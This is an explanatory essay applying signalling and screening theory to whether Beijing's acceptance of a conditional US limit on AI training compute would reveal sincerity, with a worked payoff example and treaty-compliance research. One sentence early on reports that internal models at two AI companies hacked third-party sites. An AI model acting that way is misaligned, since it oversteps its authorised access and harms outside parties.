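# Does matching a conditional AI pledge show that China is sincere?

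## What is a conditional AI pledge, and what would make a government that matches it sincere?

A conditional AI pledge is a government's promise to limit some AI activity if another government accepts an equivalent limit. Suppose the American president announces that no company in the United States will start a training run above a stated size for the next twelve months, as long as China applies the same rule to its own companies. (A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and larger runs generally produce more capable models.) Ten days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry accepts. What have American officials learned about Beijing's intentions?

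A government matches a conditional AI pledge by publicly accepting the equivalent limit, which it can do without ever keeping to it. Matching therefore shows little about sincerity at first, because a sincere government and an insincere one would both do it. The sincere government would keep to the limit for as long as American companies did. The insincere one wants American companies to pause for a year, and either plans to resume its own large training runs once that is to its advantage or never stops them and moves them to an undeclared data centre. Both would publish the same statement and get the same benefit, because American restraint starts as soon as they agree. Scher and Thiergart (2024) begin from this worry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, writing that there is "a substantial risk of defection" because some parties may see a strategic benefit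 in breaking an AI agreement.

The question became practical over the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, disclosed that their internal models had hacked third-party sites. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging Washington to back international efforts to slow automated AI development. Most of the argument since then has been about whether China would agree at all. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark doesn't address the harder case, in which Beijing says it will.

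### What a conditional pledge is not

A unilateral gesture takes effect whatever the rival does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a small one in November 2026. He promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier (the most capable models of the day), Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and finds it absurdly short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants something far bigger, a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", followed by hard negotiation.

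A government that restricts its AI development first does so before knowing whether its rival will follow. This gives the rival some evidence of its intentions, but also a chance to pull ahead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A conditional pledge removes most of that risk, but it also reveals less about either government's intentions, because Washington gives up little if Beijing refuses and Beijing gets something in return for accepting.

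A treaty involves much more than a conditional pledge, which can consist of just two announcements. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, has an executive council led by the United States and China, a technical body to coordinate verification, and rules for locating AI chips and monitoring their use. In questions reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball asked advocates of a pause what measurable condition would have to hold before the limit ended, who would decide that it held, and what would happen if the parties disagreed. Treaty negotiators have to write down answers, but two governments that only match each other's announcements may find out a year later that they had different answers in mind, and an honest disagreement about the terms would then look exactly like cheating.

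A joint statement of principle is one of the lightest forms of commitment. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not an AI system, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls the accord modest. Such a statement records a shared view but doesn't make either country's actions depend on the other's. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) gives officials a way to talk but doesn't limit what either country does.

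Some analysts doubt that countries should aim for matching limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country gets better at building AI safely and shares some of what it learns about emerging threats. It considers this far more important, for now, than agreeing to do the same things. But this approach gives observers less evidence of each side's intentions, because neither has made a promise it could break.

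### Which limits people have proposed

The imagined offer would cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for such a cap. They would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the cap is strict enough to prohibit a training run of a size that a Chinese company has already completed.

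Another proposal is a waiting period before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. It responds to the fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the work of making better AI systems until people can no longer follow the process. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In their model, the rule delayed AI able to do all AI research by a median of about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Amodei proposed the rule as American law, so it would need rewriting before Washington could offer it to Beijing as a matched limit.

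Release testing checks a finished model before it reaches users, without restricting training. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress cites a somewhat similar Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm, and wants a working group to find out what the proposal means.

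Finally, governments can rule out particular uses of AI without restricting its development. In November 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

It matters which of these Beijing accepts. A government gives up nothing by promising not to let software launch a major strike if it never intended to, but it gives up a lot if it agrees to stop its companies from training models they were about to train and then does so.

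### Three things "sincere" can mean

People who ask whether China would be sincere about an AI limit tend to mix several questions together. They may be asking whether its leaders actually fear a catastrophe from AI, whether they would keep the limit for as long as the United States did, or whether they wish the United States harm. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others.

A government could truly fear AI, eagerly match the pledge, and still cheat. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to worry, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule. The Center calls this "a cold-blooded calculation in the service of regime preservation". The same analysis holds that the party probably sees the greatest danger in a model rushed out by an American lab and believes it has its own labs under control. If so,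 fear alone would make Beijing want American companies to stop without giving it a clear reason to stop Chinese ones.

A government may also think that AI takeover is a fantasy and still want to keep a mutual limit because it slows down other things the government dislikes. Scher and colleagues list geopolitical destabilisation, mass unemployment and misuse among the risks that a halt would reduce, and they expect some people to support a halt without worrying about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). Such a government keeps its word, though for reasons an AI safety researcher might not expect.

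Goodwill is the broadest of the three and probably the least relevant. *US-China Reassurance* (He, 2025) defines reassurance as a policy of lowering the risk of war by signalling benign intentions, and lists Taiwan, the Korean Peninsula and the South China Sea first among the places where China and the United States would need it. A government could want American influence out of Asia and still fully keep an AI limit, because it didn't want to face what American labs would build without one. A friendly government could also drop the limit the first time its own companies complained.

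From here on, a sincere government is one that would keep the limit as long as the other side does, because it values lowering a shared risk, whichever risk that is. An insincere government matches the pledge to get the other side to hold back, and plans to break the limit when doing so would benefit it. Sincerity is defined this way because the American side of the bargain depends on it. American companies give up a year of large training runs in exchange for Chinese companies doing the same, and they are no worse off if the officials who enforce the Chinese rule think AI risk is overblown or dislike the United States.

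Under this definition, a sincere government may abandon the limit if American companies start breaking it, because it only promised to keep the limit as long as they did. It may also turn down a bad offer. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any pacing deal that fixes it permanently in second place, and they want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A Chinese government that refused a lopsided pledge might have kept a fairer one, so a refusal is also poor evidence about sincerity.

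### The vocabulary of signalling

Game theory studies how people and governments act when the result depends on what others do. In game theory, a government's type is the hidden fact about it that observers are trying to infer, which here is whether it is sincere. Treating the type as fixed keeps the reasoning manageable, although leaders and their views change. An observer's prior belief is how likely they thought each type was before anything happened. An American official who gives China one chance in four of being sincere has a prior of 25 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments as low, so someone persuaded by it would start with a lower prior.

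A signal is an act or statement from which an observer might learn the type. Some signals are cheap talk, meaning words that a speaker can say without sacrificing anything and that nobody can enforce. When Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, he urged countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He may have meant it, but a leader with no intention of limiting AI could have given the same speech. Cheap talk can still be true and useful. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can settle who reverses with a wave of the hand, because neither gains by misleading the other. Cheap talk fails when one side would gain from lying, as a government would if it wanted its rival to stop advancing.

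So observers look for costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It sorts them into four mechanisms, and the imagined pledge could involve any of them:

- Tying hands: Beijing announces the limit in front of foreign and domestic audiences, so that dropping it would be embarrassing.
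- Sunk costs: it pays at the start, for instance by setting up a licensing system for large training runs.
- Instalment costs: it accepts a price that keeps falling due, such as continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs: it spends money up front that it may earn back later, for example on models whose inner workings are easier to interpret.

Giving something up to match the pledge does not by itself show that a government is sincere, because an insincere government would do the same if American restraint were worth more to it. To tell the two apart, an observer needs the pledge to require a sacrifice that an insincere government would refuse to make.

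A credible commitment is a promise that the promiser will still have reason to keep when the chance to break it comes. Such a commitment can be a poor signal of sincerity. Suppose inspectors could catch any breach within a week and the penalty were ruinous. Sincere and insincere governments would both keep to the limit, so an American observer would learn little about which kind was in Beijing, but would also have much less need to know. Scher and Thiergart make this point in practical terms when they prefer verification to "relying on goodwill".

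### The same puzzle from Beijing's side

Chinese officials have to judge Washington's sincerity in the same way. In mid-September 2026, while American AI executives were calling for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering". Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, writes that the calls have come across in China as an attempt to protect the American lead. That suspicion has some basis, because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing that lead. The sequel pairs cooperation with China on AI safety with "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips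 to China.

In a post that many observers took as a list of Chinese conditions for talks, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already mostly met this demand. The US government has held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require third-party audits of frontier developers from January 2028. But the federal framework behind those restrictions is secret, so it is hard for anyone in Beijing to check. The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed later in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

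In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who thinks that way could want a limit and be ready to keep it, but still stall, ask for proof and hold something in reserve in case the Americans cheat. To Washington, that would look a lot like insincerity.

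## How can matching a pledge separate a sincere government from an insincere one?

Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1970s. An employer has to set a wage before finding out how good a worker is, and asking applicants doesn't help because the weak ones would claim to be strong. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when education would distinguish strong applicants from weak ones, even if they learned nothing useful from it.

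In Spence's example, weak applicants produce work worth 1 to the employer and strong applicants produce work worth 2. A unit of education costs a weak applicant 1, counting both money and effort, and costs a strong applicant half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A weak applicant who studied would earn 2 at a cost of 1.5, leaving 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A strong applicant who studies bears a cost of only 0.75 and keeps 1.25. Only the strong applicants study, so the employer is right to treat education as a sign of strength. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. Game theorists call this a separating outcome because the two types act differently, which reveals who is which.

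In a pooling outcome both types act alike, so an observer learns nothing about which is which. This can also happen in Spence's job market. Suppose half the applicants are strong, and the employer pays the average value of 1.5 to people with 0.4 units of education but only 1 to people without it. Everyone then gets 0.4 units, because even a weak applicant ends up with 1.1 after the cost of the education, compared with 1 without it. The employer still can't tell who is strong.

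Education can distinguish strong applicants from weak ones only if it is less of a burden for the strong, but Spence shows that even this isn't always enough. If education came only in lumps of one unit or three, one unit would be too little to deter weak applicants and three would be more than strong applicants would take on. And if the rewards of education are very large relative to the burden, everyone gets a lot of it and it stops working as a signal. That last case matters for a conditional AI pledge because a government that accepts one gets American restraint in return, whether or not it is sincere.

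Spence uses "signal" only for things a job applicant can change, and calls fixed facts such as a criminal record "indices". The distinction comes from Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, so it also fits governments. China's record on past agreements is an index, but its response to an AI pledge is a signal, which it will choose knowing that the United States is watching.

### From job applicants to rival governments

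Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, asked how a leader can convince another state that a threat or promise is serious. Fearon's two answers were tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment and reducible costs, completing the set of four that CSET uses. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that the model's reason for ruling out bluffing doesn't hold in every real case.

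In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling. An American official who sees Beijing keep an AI limit would need to know whether commitment or signalling explains it before concluding anything about Beijing's sincerity.

The leaders Fearon describes mostly want to look determined, whereas a government that matches an AI pledge wants to look trustworthy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modeled how governments can show they are trustworthy, with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions as the main case. In Kydd's model, two trustworthy governments can reassure each other if trustworthy governments will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

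Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of the model with simple payoffs. Two governments play two rounds, and in each round they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0, and a government that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A trustworthy government gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation by defecting. An untrustworthy government gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Both types lose the same amount when exploited, but only the untrustworthy type prefers exploiting the other to mutual cooperation. The model multiplies first-round payoffs by a number s, so the first round can be a small test before a bigger one.

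It takes only a little arithmetic to see when the test works. Let t be the chance that the other government is trustworthy.

- An untrustworthy government that pretends in the first round gives up s whoever it meets. Against a cooperator it gets s when it could have had 2s, and against a defector it gets −s when it could have had 0. In return, it gets to exploit a trustworthy partner in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. Pretending therefore pays only if s is less than 2t.
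- A trustworthy government gains s by cooperating with another trustworthy one and loses s by cooperating with an untrustworthy one. If t is below one half, that comes to an average loss of s(1 − 2t). Afterwards it can expect 2t from cooperating in the second round, so it takes the risk as long as s(1 − 2t) is less than 2t.

If t is one third, the first round separates the types when it is worth between two thirds of the second round and twice the second round. If t is one in ten, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25 times the second round. Kydd's central result is that some range remains however low the trust. A gesture reassures when it is large enough to deter the untrustworthy and small enough that the trustworthy are willing to make it. In the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd wrote that benign states could cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they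 are to begin with". That is true in the model, but at one in ten they would have to get the size of the gesture almost exactly right.

Outside that range, the first round of the model doesn't separate the two types. When trust is high and the first round is small, both types cooperate at first, and the untrustworthy one defects when the stakes rise. When trust is low and the first round is large, neither type cooperates. Offensive realists, scholars who hold that states must assume the worst of each other, think real governments are nearly always in one of these situations. They argue that a dishonest state could safely make any gesture that a frightened but honest state would risk.

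Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They told each player their own type and the odds that their partner was trustworthy, and paid them according to the results. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice the second. Trustworthy pairs did best in the second round after a medium-sized first round, as Kydd's model predicts.

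But they did much worse than they should have. When each player had a one in three chance of being trustworthy, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at medium stakes. Low trust also made trustworthy players less willing to cooperate, whereas Kydd's theory implies that it shouldn't matter as long as the first round is the right size. The players were students playing for about a dollar a round, so we can't infer from the experiment how officials would behave. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a well-chosen pledge would persuade American officials who start out suspicious of Beijing as readily as it persuades the players in Kydd's model.

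### A conditional offer is a screening device

In Kydd's model the governments move at the same time, and in Spence's the applicants choose their education before the employer offers a wage. With a conditional AI pledge, Washington moves first, without knowing China's type. *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) calls this a screening game, and calls it a signalling game if the informed side moves first. The encyclopedia entry *Screening And Signaling Games* traces the screening approach to 1976 work by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in which firms that lack information commit in advance to how they will respond. For example, a car insurer can't see who drives carefully, but it can offer a cheaper policy under which drivers pay for the first part of any damage themselves, and careful drivers will tend to choose it.

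Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Signalling*, stresses that the order of moves matters. One advantage of moving first is setting the terms. Spence's job market could settle on any bar between 1 and 2, or on a useless one, depending on what employers happened to believe. An American president who makes a conditional offer sets the bar by choosing how large a training run to forbid, for how long, and with what inspections.

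Kydd's *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001) uses this kind of screening to explain why NATO made Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic meet a set of standards before admitting them. The candidates wanted to get in, as Beijing might want American labs to slow down, so NATO had to make the standards demanding enough that states more committed to cooperation would meet them and half-hearted ones would rather stay out.

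A conditional AI offer, unlike a unilateral gesture, rewards both sincere and insincere governments for accepting. Accepting therefore separates the two only if the limit would harm an insincere government more than the reward would help it.

### A worked example

The following illustration builds on these models, using invented numbers for how much each thing is worth to the government in Beijing.

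- Refusing the pledge is worth 0.
- American restraint is worth B = 10 to either type of government.
- Keeping the limit costs c. This is the depth of the pledge, meaning how much Beijing gives up compared with what it would have done anyway.
- The lower shared risk from AI is worth R = 8 to a sincere government and nothing to an insincere one.
- Breaking the limit later, when it suits, is worth G = 4 to an insincere government and nothing to a sincere one.
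- A secret training programme is worth A = 6 if nobody finds it, and hiding it costs K = 3. Inspectors find it with probability p, in which case Beijing loses L = 20. That loss includes the end of American restraint.

A sincere government that matches the pledge and keeps it gets B + R − c, or 18 − c. An insincere government can pretend in two ways. If it waits, keeping the limit for now and breaking it later, it gets B + G − c, or 14 − c. If it hides, breaking the limit in secret while claiming to keep it, it gets B + (1 − p)A − K − pL, or 13 − 26p.

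The table gives the results for a shallow and a deep pledge, each with weak and strong monitoring.

| | Weak monitoring (p = 0.1) | Strong monitoring (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow pledge (c = 5)** | Sincere government accepts and gets 13. Insincere government accepts and hides for 10.4 (waiting would pay 9). | Sincere government accepts and gets 13. Insincere government accepts and waits for 9 (hiding would pay −2.6). |
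| **Deep pledge (c = 15)** | Sincere government accepts and gets 3. Insincere government accepts and hides for 10.4 (waiting would pay −1). | Sincere government accepts and gets 3. Insincere government refuses and gets 0 (waiting would pay −1, hiding −2.6). |

A pledge can be shallow or deep, and its monitoring can be weak or strong. In three of these four cases, Beijing agrees to match the pledge whether or not it is sincere, so American officials learn nothing about its sincerity from its agreement. Only a deep pledge with strong monitoring separates a sincere government from an insincere one.

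In this example, a deeper pledge doesn't separate the two governments without monitoring. A government that cheats in secret never bears the cost of the limit, c, so it would still accept if Washington demanded a pledge three times as deep. The deeper pledge would only hurt the sincere government, lowering its payoff from 13 to 3. On these numbers, cheating in secret has a higher payoff than refusing until the chance of getting caught passes one half.

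The example also assumes that a sincere government keeps its word, because it defines sincerity that way. But with a deep pledge and weak monitoring, hiding would yield 10.4 and keeping the limit would yield 3, which would strongly tempt even a government that was truly worried about AI. Monitoring therefore helps a sincere government keep its pledge, as well as exposing an insincere one. When p is 0.6, the assumption is no longer needed, because hiding would lose 2.6.

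### How deep the pledge has to be

Suppose monitoring is good enough to rule out hiding. An insincere government that matches the pledge and waits to break out later gets 14 − c, so it won't match if c is above 14. A sincere government gets 18 − c, so it matches only if c is below 18. A pledge therefore separates the two types when its cost, c, is between 14 and 18, and only then. In general, c must be between B + G and B + R. This is possible only if R is greater than G, meaning that a sincere Beijing values the lower risk more than an insincere Beijing would value a later breakout.

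This may not hold for AI. If breaking the limit at the right moment were worth 9 instead of 4, a pledge would have to cost more than 19 to deter a government that planned to wait for that moment, but a sincere government would already refuse at 18. Patell and Guest (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that an aggressive state might feign restraint until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word, because the prize could be much larger than any ordinary penalty.

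Waiting may also get more attractive as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Computing power keeps growing while both hold back, so the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it would need to reach the leader's frozen level. On Gan's illustrative assumptions, it would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause and 5.74 months if it started two years in. In the example above, G would then rise over time, and a pledge deep enough to separate the types in the first year might not be deep enough in the third.

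The example also favors the test by assuming that the waiting government bears the whole burden of the limit, c, before it breaks out. Suppose it can leave halfway through, after bearing half of c and benefiting from half of the American restraint. It then gets 5 + 4 − c/2, which is positive until c reaches 18. The sincere government also walks away at 18, so no depth of limit separates the two. A burden that Beijing could spread over the whole term and drop at any time would be a worse test than the same burden at the start.

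American restraint makes a pledge more attractive to sincere and insincere governments alike, so the pledge has to demand more to separate them. Suppose instead that Beijing limits its own training for nothing in return, and that R and G stay the same. (This is generous, because shared risk would fall less if American labs carried on.) The payoff is then 4 − c from waiting and 8 − c from keeping the limit, so the gesture separates the two kinds of government if c is between 4 and 8. With American restraint worth 10, c has to be between 14 and 18. The range is the same width, but Beijing has to give up far more before its agreement is evidence of sincerity. The more Beijing wants American companies to stop, the less its agreement to a limit of any given depth reveals.

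The value of c can also be too high to separate the two governments. At c = 20, with strong monitoring, a sincere government would get −2 from matching and refuse, and an insincere one would refuse too. Spence's education model has the same problem when education comes only in fixed amounts. For Beijing, c might be close to 0 for a promise not to let software launch a major strike and 30 for a ban on all large training runs, with no pledge on offer in between. Washington doesn't know the real values, so it could easily miss the range even if it tried to hit it.

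A pledge deeper than necessary isn't much use either. Spence noticed that raising the education requirement between 1 and 2 did not improve the sorting and only used up more of the strong applicants' money and effort. A pledge costing 17 would sort governments no better than one costing 15, though the higher figure might be safer if Washington suspected that it had underestimated G.

The shallow, well-monitored pledge can still be worthwhile, because even an insincere government that has accepted it keeps the limit, at least for now. It would lose 2.6 by hiding and gain 9 by waiting.

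In Gan's model, monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat without trust. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. Each side's payoffs are known, so there are no hidden types to discover. Both countries would cheat if they were sure of getting away with it, because a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to either of them, compared with 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1.0 for an open race. But a 32 per cent chance of detection within the first twelve months is enough to make cheating no better than compliance, because a cheat who is caught ends up in the open race.

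This works only if the victim would respond to cheating. In Gan's numbers, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so its rival should expect it to restart. The loss of 20 in the example above also depends on the victim responding. If Beijing thought an American president would rather ignore a violation than admit that the agreement had failed, L would be much smaller, and Beijing would gain from hiding even with good inspectors. The cost of monitoring also matters. In Gan's illustration, doubling it makes voluntary cooperation impossible from the first day.

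### Why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one

Much of the theory of costly signals developed from the study of threats. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to look more willing to fight than its rival thinks it is, so that the rival will give way. In reassurance, it tries to look less dangerous. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that credible signals are systematically harder to send in reassurance, for three reasons that all apply to a matched AI pledge.

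When power is shifting, a rising state's cooperation reveals less about its intentions than its threats do. If it threatens to fight over something today, it will probably be even more willing to fight once it is stronger, so its growth makes the threat more believable. But a weak state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while a stronger one could still hold it back, and to stop later. Yoder thinks this is why American observers found China so hard to read in the early 2000s. China cooperated with American-led institutions, but some observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same in order to keep growing without opposition. A hostile Chinese government that expected to be much stronger in AI in three years would have the same reason to match a pledge now.

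Patell and Guest add that a government's type may change, especially as it gains power. An American official might correctly conclude that the current leadership in Beijing was sincere and still be wrong about the government that decides two years later whether to keep the limit.

Another difficulty is that a sincere government has few ways to reassure a rival without making itself worse off, according to Yoder. A state that gives up weapons or a technology is more exposed to its rival, and to everyone else, even if it never meant any harm. By contrast, a leader who really will fight loses nothing by making a public threat, since they don't expect to back down and be embarrassed. Public opinion is also less likely to hold leaders to promises they make to a rival, because voters who dislike the rival may not mind when their leader breaks one. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished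 broken assurances less than broken threats, or didn't punish them at all.

Yoder concludes that an arms control agreement is a credible signal of good intentions only if it favours the other side, since otherwise a hostile state would sign it for its own advantage. The same holds in the worked example, where separating the types requires c to be greater than B + G. Leaving aside the lower risk, the limit must set Beijing back by more than it gains from American restraint. That is hard to reconcile with an "equivalent" limit, which negotiators would presumably design so that neither side came out behind. It is harder still to reconcile with Goldstein and Salib's expectation that China will reject any deal that fixes it permanently in second place. Washington may therefore learn least from the terms that Beijing is most likely to accept.

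Yoder's remaining difficulty is that a rival often can't tell the motive behind an act. China's push into the South China Sea might be for natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national pride, and only some of those would worry Washington much. In bargaining, states have a reason to be clear about what they care about most, because they want concessions on it. In the 1960s, the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia so that its commitment to Berlin would be easier to believe. A state trying to reassure a rival has the opposite incentive, and will attribute anything alarming to motives the rival doesn't mind. If Beijing accepted an AI limit, it might be because it feared AI, because its companies were short of chips and had little to lose, or because it wanted help on trade. Its public explanation wouldn't show which, since a government with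 any of these motives would give the reassuring one.

Yoder thinks reassurance is possible and mentions some ways a stronger state can make pretending less attractive. One is to keep up limited precautions whatever the rival does, so that a hostile state gains less by feigning friendship. In the example, Washington might match the training limit but keep its controls on chip exports, making its offer worth 6 to Beijing instead of 10. An insincere government would then stop gaining from waiting at c = 10, while a sincere one would accept any c up to 14. The United States would give away less, and a shallower pledge would be enough to tell the two governments apart. But a sincere Beijing might take the remaining controls as evidence that Washington was pretending.

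## When would matching cost an insincere Chinese government little?

The worked example gave each pledge an invented cost, and the result depended on that cost. Nobody can look up the real cost to Beijing. But an AI pledge with certain features would cost an insincere government little to match, and American negotiators could look for those features before making an offer.

### A ceiling higher than China would reach

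Scholars who study treaties ran into this problem in the 1990s, after several found that governments nearly always keep the agreements they sign and concluded that enforcement doesn't matter much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals improve school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by three quarters, and fifteen in a district that kept them. Orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't consider that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

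Governments rarely spend years negotiating terms they expect to break, so Downs and colleagues look at how much each treaty requires governments to give up. They find that many well-kept treaties require little. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Montreal Protocol limits ozone-destroying chemicals, but most of the fall in emissions came before governments ratified it. Their model of a tariff agreement suggests why more demanding treaties are harder to sustain. If both sides start with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold them to a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't hold them to a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

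Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the idea on Article VIII, an International Monetary Fund rule. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments abroad for things like imports. Among the countries that eventually signed, the share with such restrictions fell from 70 per cent to 31 per cent about four years before signing. In those four years, they already behaved like countries that had signed. Von Stein concluded that the treaty mostly screened for countries that were going to comply anyway and did little to constrain them.

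Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government may drop its restrictions early because it is about to sign, and one that has staked its reputation on a promise will try harder to keep it when times are bad. Von Stein's estimate of the treaty's effect was smaller than an earlier one by Simmons, and Simmons and Hopkins traced much of the difference to modelling choices unrelated to selection.

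If treaties screen at all, a signature carries information, but accepting the IMF's Article VIII mainly showed that a country could keep the rule without much trouble. The IMF also gives no direct reward for signing, so a government that expected to break the rule had little to gain from accepting it. A conditional AI pledge does offer a reward, American restraint, which an insincere government would want.

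A pledge that no company in either country will train a model with more than 10^26 operations would leave much of the work at one of the leading American companies unaffected. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more.

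Matching would be easy for an insincere government if the pledge barely restricted Chinese companies, which have far less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 they owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and that their share had been falling. The estimate leaves out some chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, report that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one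 twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

None of this prevents China from doing a run of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 in about a month. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese companies' access to foreign cloud services this year is equivalent to a million H100s. But these companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and a company with few chips has good reason not to tie them up for a month on a single run. If no Chinese company planned such a run in the next year, Beijing would give up nothing by accepting the ceiling.

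How much the pledge would constrain Beijing depends on the ceiling. A ceiling of 10^27 would almost certainly not constrain it, and one of 10^26 might constrain it little for a year or two. The 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose would be a significant constraint, because Chinese companies have already trained models above it. Before setting a ceiling, Washington would need to estimate what Chinese companies would train without a pledge. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes for this estimate, the situation at the time of signing or the trend leading up to it.

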